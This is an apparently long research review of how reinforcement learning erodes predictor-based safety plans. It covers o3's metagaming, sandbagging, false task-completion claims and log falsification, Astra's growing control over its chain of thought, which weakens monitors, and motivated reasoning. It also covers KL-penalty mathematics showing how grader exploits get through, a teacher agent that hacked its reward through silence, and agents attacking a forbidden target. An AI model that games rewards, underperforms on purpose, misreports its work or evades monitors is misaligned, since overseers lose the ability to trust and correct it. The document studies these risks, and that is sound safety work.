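| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | No comparison given |
| Underperforming on a quiz to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
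| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

The result in the last row may be a real success, or the model may have learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of the text. The researchers could not yet tell which. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

Some safety plans need a model with no stake in results. That assumption no longer holds for how models are trained, because training now reinforces outputs according to a grader's reaction. The metagaming results make it likely that this has partly carried over into how the model reasons, but they don't show how often thoughts about the grader determine what the model does.

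### Reasoning that people can read

A base model writes a line of reasoning because people write lines like it. Outcome-based training then reinforces the lines that tend to come before correct answers. At first these are mostly lines a person might write, because the model learned to reason from human text. But a reward that depends only on the answer does nothing to keep the reasoning similar to what people write.

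o3's vocabulary shows some drift. During training it came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more and more for graders and overseers outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. In the tests they looked at most closely, the model also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 used the name loosely in thoughts about deception, evaluation or alignment.

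Reasoning in ordinary English can mislead too. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to favour a certain kind of answer. Depending on the setting, they rewarded safe choices over gambles, gambles, immediate payoffs, delayed payoffs or compliance with harmful requests. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the best and the worst of them, repeating the process ten times. They then tested it with a "constitution" in the prompt, a list of principles that told it to do the opposite of what it had been trained to do.

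The models increasingly ignored the constitution and wrote arguments that their choices satisfied it. In one question, the choice was between a garden that might contain treasures or nothing and a bamboo grove certain to contain a few useful tools. Under the constitution, the model was supposed to maximise the possible payoff. The model trained for safety chose the grove and wrote that its certainty was the highest potential reward.

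Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, and they had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judge how genuine the reasoning was. The judge detected the overall increase in motivated reasoning but was hard to calibrate. With one prompt it flagged many honest answers, and with an earlier one it missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning. In a few cases, it marked an answer right when it saw the reasoning but wrong when it saw the answer alone.

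The experiment is fairly artificial. It used a single model with 8 billion parameters and fewer than 240 training examples in each setting, and it created the conflict on purpose. Training on best and worst answers also differs from the method behind R1. Asking the model for its own view before it worked through the constitution increased the effect, although the effect also appeared without that step. Still, developers commonly create a similar conflict when they find that training has produced an unwanted habit, such as flattery, and add an instruction against it. In Howe and Carroll's settings, the model followed the habit over the instruction and rationalized doing so in its written reasoning.

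The most recent evidence comes from a far larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports a substantial decrease in how much overseers can learn from Astra's chain of thought. In the main tests, a second model, the monitor, reads a record of Astra's work and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer. When the monitor had only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty. In several tests, most of the gap disappeared when Astra and Sol wrote similar amounts.

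In a few tests it did not close. In one, which attached a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as in Howe and Carroll's results. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's. Across all the tests, a monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, though some of that gain came from errors in the monitoring of Sol.

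OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought on request, such as by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Overseers want a low score, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one case, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk, as instructed, and still answered a history question correctly.

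This control grew over the course of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating whether outcome rewards caused it. The company was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture were not responsible. The architecture was a natural suspect because Astra uses looped transformers, which can do more computation internally before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts found this design alarming, mainly because other companies might copy it and take it further. One clue to the cause is that control over the text rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning.

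OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If a task is too hard for Astra to do without written reasoning, the monitors still have that reasoning to read.

### Visible reasoning against a stronger silent model

The critic who objected to treating RLHF as special agreed that reinforcement learning makes a given model riskier, but he still preferred a small model trained to reason in writing to an equally capable large one that does all its reasoning internally.

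In his example, a large and a small model learn arithmetic with remainders. The large one learns to give the answer at once. The small one can't, so its developers reward it for reaching the answer step by step, and it becomes just as accurate. Its written steps probably reflect how it solves the problem, because it couldn't do so without them. Overseers can check this by altering a step and seeing whether the answer goes wrong.

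Brandes rejected the assumption of equal capability because he wanted developers to avoid dangerous levels of capability. He also pointed out that a pure language model can write out its steps. The critic doubted that such models would ever be good enough at long chains of reasoning, and expected developers who gave up reinforcement learning to build larger, more opaque models. Brandes agreed that pure language models would be weaker and considered this an advantage. Another commenter questioned whether the reasoning took place in the visible text, which they described as a projection of a process that remains a black box.

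The critic has the stronger argument if developers are going to reach a given level of capability anyway and the model needs its written reasoning. Astra puts the second condition in doubt, and heavy reinforcement learning evidently does not guarantee it. With written reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models. According to the system card, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle in this mode may have grown about tenfold.

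The readability premise is weaker but still partly holds, because a monitor can still learn a good deal from long chains of thought. The plan by Hubinger and colleagues has a stricter requirement, that the text be a prediction of how a trustworthy person would reason, and training no longer provides a basis for it.

### People taking the actions

Training doesn't affect this premise, which depends on what developers connect a model to. A company can give a heavily trained model only a text box, or turn a fairly pure predictor into an agent by running it in a loop with tools and a goal, as programmers did with GPT-4. A commenter on Brandes's post thought people would always turn predictors into agents because they want a system that does their work rather than one that tells them what to do.

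The premise that a person approves the model's actions holds wherever someone enforces it. But approval offers less protection than it used to, because the person relies on the model's account of the action, and outcome rewards have made that account less dependable.

### Whether the model has long-term goals

This shows that a model trained on outcomes is no longer a pure predictor, but it doesn't prove that the model is pursuing a long-term goal. The reward for an attempt depends only on that attempt, so a model gains nothing in training from caring about what happens afterwards. A long-term goal would have to arise as a side effect, or survive because a model that had one behaved well in order to protect it. The second possibility is deceptive alignment, which worried Hubinger and colleagues.

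Outcome rewards remove some of the reasons for thinking deception unlikely. Deception requires situational awareness, which pretraining does little to develop. But metagaming, a form of situational awareness, grew during o3's training without anyone aiming for it. Deception also requires concern for the future, and evidence of that is harder to find.

Bengio argues that we should expect more capable agents to try to stay in operation and gain control. In his account, a larger model trained for longer gets better at finding actions that achieve its goals, and staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal. He therefore proposes predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This assumes that training produces goals that stay fairly stable from one task to another. A model that had instead learned thousands of separate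 tricks for passing tests might act like a goal-seeker within each task but show no consistent aim across them.

The quiz in which o3 could underperform comes closest to a direct test, because the bad consequence would come after the quiz. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the released o3 seemed to underperform at least partly because of consequences for deployment or for its capabilities, and that the behaviour persisted under many variations of the test. But its rate of underperformance was only 1.7% at the end of the capability stage they followed. Most of the rise to 10.8% came later, so the rise is hard to attribute to that stage of outcome rewards.

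A model can also have goals in a way that is closer to the simulator picture. According to the AI company Anthropic's persona selection model (2026), training after pretraining still selects a character that the predictor can portray. The goals then belong to the character, like those of the con man in a base model's letter. If this is right, developers should worry about which character their rewards select, and they can expect it to resemble the people and fictional figures in the training text.

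Yue and colleagues' findings fit this view, since the base model could already write what the trained model wrote. o3's private vocabulary fits it less well, because few human characters write like that. Other experiments have produced models with a villainous persona, some by letting the models learn to cheat. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for such a persona in o3 and found none, even where o3 took misaligned actions. This doesn't settle the question, because o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking in the period they studied, so its training may have done little to select a character who cheats. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also couldn't tell from o3's chains of thought why it took the misaligned actions.

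Astra is evidence that more reinforcement learning doesn't always make behaviour worse. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra took serious misaligned actions in 34, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these actions appeared to be part of a broader misaligned plan. In a test designed after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Astra never went after a forbidden target, while Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting.

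However, Astra showed more awareness of being tested. In the coding simulation, its reasoning indicated this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested a near-final version for three days and found remarks about being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given that rate and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

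## Anchoring reinforcement learning to the pretrained model

If the case for the predictor plans' safety rests on pretraining, one response is to limit how far reinforcement learning can move the model from its pretrained state. Most RLHF recipes already do this with a KL penalty, which Hubinger and colleagues saw as one way to help a trained model remain a predictor. The mathematics of the penalty is the best formal support for the conditioning hypothesis, but it also shows how a model can learn an exploit despite the penalty. Several developers of reasoning models have weakened or dropped the penalty.

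### The penalised objective and its optimum

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y to prompt x, let π(y|x) be the same probability for the model in training, and let r(x, y) be the reward. Without a penalty, training maximises the expected reward, E[r]. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the model that does this best puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. The paper calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, researchers have seen it as repetitive and less fluent text in translation, summarisation and story generation.

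With the penalty, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from the pretrained model. Software usually applies the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the penalty for each token is about β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, while the reward normally arrives at the end of the answer.

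The best model under this objective has a simple formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Written out as a sum over answers, with the prompt left out for brevity, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*. The objective is then

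J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Training cannot change Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, which means

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best model is the pretrained model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, uses the same formula. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this method solves the formula for the reward, so developers can train on pairs of better and worse answers without building a separate reward model.

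### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. It multiplies the two and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues illustrate this with offensive text. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then the likelihood is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the pretrained model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.1, the likelihood is the same probability raised to the tenth power, as if the text had passed ten independent checks.

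If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratios between correct answers stay as they were in the pretrained model. In the earlier example of a base model that usually begins its proofs with induction but succeeds more often with contradiction, 18 of every 32 correct proofs begin with contradiction. With a small β, the optimal model would therefore begin with contradiction about 56% of the time. It would stop producing failures but keep the base model's mix of successes, as one would expect from a predictor of "proofs that turned out to be correct". Without the penalty, the objective would not favour 56% over 100%.

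Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether this kind of training should be thought of as reinforcement learning. Maximising reward without the penalty makes the text degenerate. Generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to penalised reinforcement learning by minimising a slightly different divergence. They conclude that the good results come from the penalty. They also note that a developer can approximate the target distribution without training, for example by discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again.

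This result supports the conditioning hypothesis only as a claim about outputs. A system that plans its answers internally would satisfy the formula equally well if its outputs had the right frequencies, so the result doesn't rule out Hubinger and colleagues' scenario in which planning machinery takes over. Real training runs also only approximate the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The "evidence" is only as reliable as the reward, and in two well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

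### How an exploit gets through

Suppose the base model gives an honest answer with probability 0.999 and exploits a flaw in the grader with probability 0.001. The honest answer earns a reward of 0.5 and the exploit earns 1. By the formula, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.5/β).

| β | Factor on the exploit's odds | Exploit's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% |
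| 0.1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional exploit into the normal behaviour. The model would use the exploit half the time at a β of about 0.072, but developers couldn't calculate this in advance, because they don't know how likely an unknown exploit is or how much reward it would earn. R1-Zero's penalty had a β of 0.001. Taken at face value, this would let training multiply the exploit's probability relative to other behaviour by about 10²¹⁷, so the penalty would prevent almost nothing that the base model could conceivably produce. These figures describe the optimum, though, and a real run can end long before reaching it, especially if the model never happens to try the exploit.

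Even if the model switched completely to the exploit, its divergence from the base model would be only log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In general, switching to a behaviour to which the base model gives probability p requires a divergence of at most log(1/p), however harmful the behaviour is.

The penalty can be even less effective if errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as the error gets larger. Imagine that one answer in a million has a reward inflated by 1,000, and one in a trillion has a reward inflated by a million. Moving 1% of the model's probability to the one-in-a-million answers increases the divergence by about 0.08 nats and the expected reward by 10. Moving 0.5% to the one-in-a-trillion answers increases the divergence by about 0.11 nats and the expected reward by 5,000. If the tail continues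 this way, a model can gain unlimited apparent reward with almost no divergence, without its answers getting any better. A reward that is always 0 or 1 can't contain errors this large, so the danger is mainly with learned reward models that have unbounded scores.

### When the anchor is only an imitation

The pretrained model approximates the people who wrote its training text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a model close to an imitation of trusted people may not keep it close to the people themselves.

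Pretraining makes KL(τ‖π₀) small, where τ is the behaviour of the trusted people, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π₀) small. This doesn't guarantee that π is close to τ, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the people never delete a log file, and the base model deletes it with probability 1 in 1,000. Then KL(τ‖π₀) is only 0.001. A trained model that also deletes the file once in 1,000 attempts has zero divergence from the base model, but its divergence from the people, KL(π‖τ), is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

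Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that this gap is hard to close in new situations. It concerns an idealised imitator, ξ, that considers every computer program that might describe how the demonstrators behave. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. The imitator's forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

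Now suppose an event E happens for the first time. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, and let h be the history so far. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π, or rule for choosing actions, that expects to achieve more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d, measured in bits

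Here d is a small constant that covers the code for planning and a few other operations. The third term is harder to interpret, but simple patterns in how well the imitator has predicted the history can make it smaller. The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrators were.

The proof pairs every program the imitator considers with a variant that behaves the same until E happens and then pursues high reward. Adding this switch lengthens the program by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so the variant starts with at least 2⁻Δ times the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so the data up to then cannot change their relative weights. The imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2⁻Δ to the demonstrators now starting to pursue reward. A reinforcement-learning agent can then pursue reward itself while diverging from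 the imitator by at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20, for example, the imitator would give the switch a chance of about one in a million, and making it would add 13.9 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator. The increase would be the same whether the new behaviour lasted for ten steps or ten million. The agent can also copy the imitator, adding no divergence, until something unprecedented happens, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

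More training data helps very little, because some simple events will still be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in a baby's second month. The adult's is more complex, but new things still happen to adults. They prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

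Another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that with a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that are best according to the flawed reward become more likely, even if the base model copies the trusted people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

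They first tried an ordinary penalty with a constant weight, but they couldn't find a good setting. When the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard limit into the agent, capping its total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per episode.

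With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long series of silences gives a steady reward. The agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish the pattern. Continuing it then used almost none, because a base model assigns high probability to more empty lines after a run of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. With 10 nats, it could not force silence, but it used nearly all of its allowance trying and had moderate success.

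GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. Lengthening the episode without increasing the allowance lowered the divergence per token but did not make the behaviour more normal. Empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. Monitoring only the average divergence per token can therefore be misleading.

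The experiment also suggests that the imitation gap is real. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a 10-nat limit roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing while a student apologises for bothering them. If they're right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the base model.

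The evidence has clear limits, several of which Cohen and colleagues state. Their theorem is about an unrealistic algorithm, and both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test it directly. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour with only a small penalty for diverging from it. It doesn't confirm another step in their argument, that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. The experiment also used a single task, with a crude reward and an older model as the judge.

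### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the anchor instead. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose three explanations give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

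The guarantee holds if the true explanation is in the set, because the imitator then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so any limit on the first also limits the second. In particular, an agent within the limit never does something that the demonstrators would never do. Developers can enlarge the set to make it as likely as they want that it contains the true explanation, but a larger set also leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

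One drawback is that people have to remain available to answer those requests, since in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation the explanations may agree on so little that the agent can't act at all. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, because the sum of its cubes over an infinite future is finite. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. Comparing several trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

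The remedy also limits what the system can achieve. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the title *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards can be extended to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably can be too. The first answered that rewards extend further, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when the steps towards it look like nothing a person would do. That answer seems right, and it applies to any anchor based on human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that reinforcement learning could reach.

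Quantilization, which Taylor studied in 2016 and which Cohen and colleagues describe as closely related, limits the optimisation more directly. A quantilizer samples from the base model's answers, but only from the best-scoring fraction q, so no answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If q is 1%, an exploit with a base probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 10%, however much reward it earns. This avoids the sudden jump that comes with a smaller β. However, at the same q, an action the demonstrators would never take can still become up to 100 times as likely if the base model gives it some probability. The quantilizer's typical answer is also only about as good as the top 1% of the base model's attempts.

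*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the pessimism but drops the imitator. The agent maximises reward nearly all the time. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a very bad reward, −L, is also possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards from familiar behaviour, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. For example, if L is 100 and familiar behaviour earns nearly 1, a 2% chance of the bad reward brings the expected value down to about −1. When the expected value falls that low, a safe mentor, such as a human operator, takes over.

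The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times so that it can learn. The chance of starting such a period falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it won't trigger any sufficiently simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor does. The proofs assume another idealised agent that no computer can run, so this proposal also remains theoretical.

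### What reasoning recipes do with the penalty

Cutting-edge language models can no longer safely be assumed to be KL-regularised to a predictive base model, though Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all of them were. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the KL penalty. Its developers argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, but that a model learning long chains of thought can move a long way, so the restriction isn't necessary. They focus on performance and don't consider whether the distance matters for safety.

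DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on the 2024 AIME from almost zero to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same base. The step-by-step results divide the improvement among other changes and give no separate figure for removing the penalty for moving away from the base model. DAPO still clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range around its value in the previous version of the model. But clipping doesn't measure distance from the base model, so many small updates can still add up to a large change.

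Other developers have also removed the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in doing so. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo were also trained without it. They explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the results, but warn that dropping it makes reward hacking more likely when the grader is a learned reward model or another language model.

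Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty but sets β at only 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's value. The report suggests that removing the penalty may suit base models that have had no further training. Nvidia instead started from a small model that could already reason, and found that the penalty kept training stable and the outputs varied. Eventually, though, the penalty began to dominate and progress slowed. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, usually when test scores fell or stopped improving.

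Such resets undo the anchor, as the formula for the optimum shows. If a first round of training reaches its optimum, the new reference is π₀ exp(r/β). A second round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, giving π₀ exp(2r/β), the same result as a single round with half the β. After i rounds, the effective penalty is β/i. In the example with the exploit, a penalty of 0.1 limits the exploit to 13% in the first round, but it can reach 96% after one reset. Real rounds usually stop before their optimum, so the effect would be slower. Still, repeated resets tie the model to its own recent versions, and the pretrained model's influence fades.

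Some penalties also don't do what the formula describes. Software has to estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the obvious way of training on this estimate has no effect on average. The simplest estimate is log π(y) − log π₀(y). If the program differentiates it directly, π₀ drops out because it doesn't depend on the parameters, and the average of what remains is

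Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Another common estimate, π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1, which Nvidia's recipe uses, does restrain the model. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that putting it in the training loss penalises KL(π₀‖π) for each token, which reverses the order of the two models. The reversed penalty mainly discourages a model from dropping what the base model would do, and does less to stop it from adding something new. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, the best model under this penalty would choose the exploit about 80% of the time instead of 13%.

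Developers can fix this by subtracting the simple estimate from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. With a 7-billion-parameter model and β = 0.05, *A Comedy of Estimators* found that the correct version did better than the reversed one by an average of about 6% on the kinds of task used in training and 19% on college science questions, which were not among them.

The evidence that a small penalty prevents bad outcomes is modest. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards based on their own certainty, which tends to make them more certain and less varied. A penalty of 0.005 slowed this in a 7-billion-parameter model under all four versions of the reward, but in a smaller model it only moderately reduced the eventual collapse.

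Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. They argue that reward hacking often exploits a narrow peak in the reward, where a small change in the answer makes a large difference to the score. Gradient regularisation penalises the model for settling where the reward is this sensitive. In one experiment, a very small model learned to fool the model grading its mathematics, and its true accuracy collapsed, which did not happen with gradient regularisation. The method also beat a KL penalty in their RLHF tests and with rule-based mathematics rewards. Their theory doesn't show that the method avoids errors spread over a broad, flat region, and it was developed for continuous actions, whereas text is discrete.

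This replacement may keep the reward accurate, but it has a further drawback for a safety plan built on predictors, because it includes no comparison with the pretrained model. Training with no penalty also lacks this comparison. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it reasons like the people in its training text or in a private code. How close such a model stays to its base depends mostly on where it started and how long the training lasted, unless its developers pull it back afterwards, for example by averaging its weights with those of the earlier model.

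## Diluting what reinforcement learning added

After reinforcement learning, developers can also move the model part of the way back towards its base model. The method that takes the least compute is to average the two models' weights (their parameters), which needs no further training. A slower method is to retrain, either by teaching the base model from filtered outputs of the reinforcement-learned one or by training the reinforcement-learned model on more ordinary text. Either way, developers aim to remove more of an unwanted disposition, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, than of the skill that reinforcement learning added.

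### Averaging the weights

Weight interpolation uses the formula

θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_RL − θ_base)

where θ stands for all of a model's parameters. If a parameter is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the reinforcement-learned model, it becomes 0.24 at α = 0.5. Setting α to 1 gives the reinforcement-learned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model.

The models in between may not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two good networks can be a bad one. Averaging often succeeds anyway. The usual explanation is that models trained from the same starting point tend to stay in one basin, a region of parameter space where the loss remains low. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced the method under the name WiSE-FT, averaged an image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed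 high along the straight line between the two.

Reinforcement learning looks well suited to dilution because it changes a model's outputs relatively little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. With reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, the model improved at the new task while its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised training to a similar level made it lose much more of its earlier ability. They explain that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text the model already writes, whereas supervised training can pull the model towards text quite unlike its own. But they measured closeness by outputs, and similar outputs don't guarantee that interpolating linearly between the weights before and after training is safe.

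*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that a shared pretrained ancestor is enough to keep the loss bounded when interpolating between a "thinking" model and an ordinary instruction-following one. There are counterexamples. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the line between two related reasoning models crossed a sharp barrier past the halfway point, and interpolation destroyed the solution. *LEMUR* (2026) reports poor results from averaging two policies for a simulated running robot, even though both started from the same initial weights. However, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier between a language model trained with DeepSeek's method and one trained with evolution strategies, a different way of searching for better weights. Developers would need to test the intermediate points for each pair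 of models.

### The two curves to compare

Let C(α) be a capability score, such as accuracy on competition problems, and D(α) the rate of an unwanted behaviour. The share of the added capability that remains is

c(α) = [C(α) − C(0)] / [C(1) − C(0)]

and the same formula with D gives d(α), the share of the disposition that remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that reinforcement learning raises accuracy from 20% to 80% and cheating from 0% to 40%. If a model partway along the line has 65% accuracy and cheats 10% of the time, it keeps 75% of the added skill and 25% of the added cheating. Interpolation is useful only if d falls faster than c. It should also do better than an earlier checkpoint (a saved version) from the same training run, which would be another free way to get a less heavily trained model.

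Capability may not fall smoothly. When *OckBench* (2025) mixed the thinking and instruction-following versions of a Qwen3 model, stable reasoning began only once the thinking version had about 60% of the weight. Moving a model back toward its base version can also improve other qualities that matter for predictors. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 models. Calibration, or how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, got worse as the instruction-tuned version's share rose, but the averaged models still did better than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late fine-tuning checkpoints to combine the variety of the early ones with the accuracy of the late ones.

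Measuring the disposition is harder. A weakened model may cheat less often only because it can no longer find the exploit. Conversely, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that a loss of capability can lower a model's alignment scores without changing its disposition.

### A published curve for a side effect of training

No one seems to have published a curve that tracks reward hacking or scheming between a base model and its reinforcement-learned version. The nearest evidence is in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026), which studies emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

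Their models had learned the bad advice through supervised training of an adapter, a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model. Zhou and Rodolà mixed each adapter with a harmless one in varying proportions. They then measured how much remained of the narrow behaviour that training had targeted and of the broad misalignment that had come with it. One set of mixtures gave these results:

| Share of harmless adapter | Qwen2.5-14B: broad misalignment left | Qwen2.5-14B: narrow behaviour left | Llama-3.1-8B: broad misalignment left | Llama-3.1-8B: narrow behaviour left |
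|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 85% | 63% | 82% |
| 20% | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| 30% | 34% | 50% | 16% | 46% |
| 40% | 5% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

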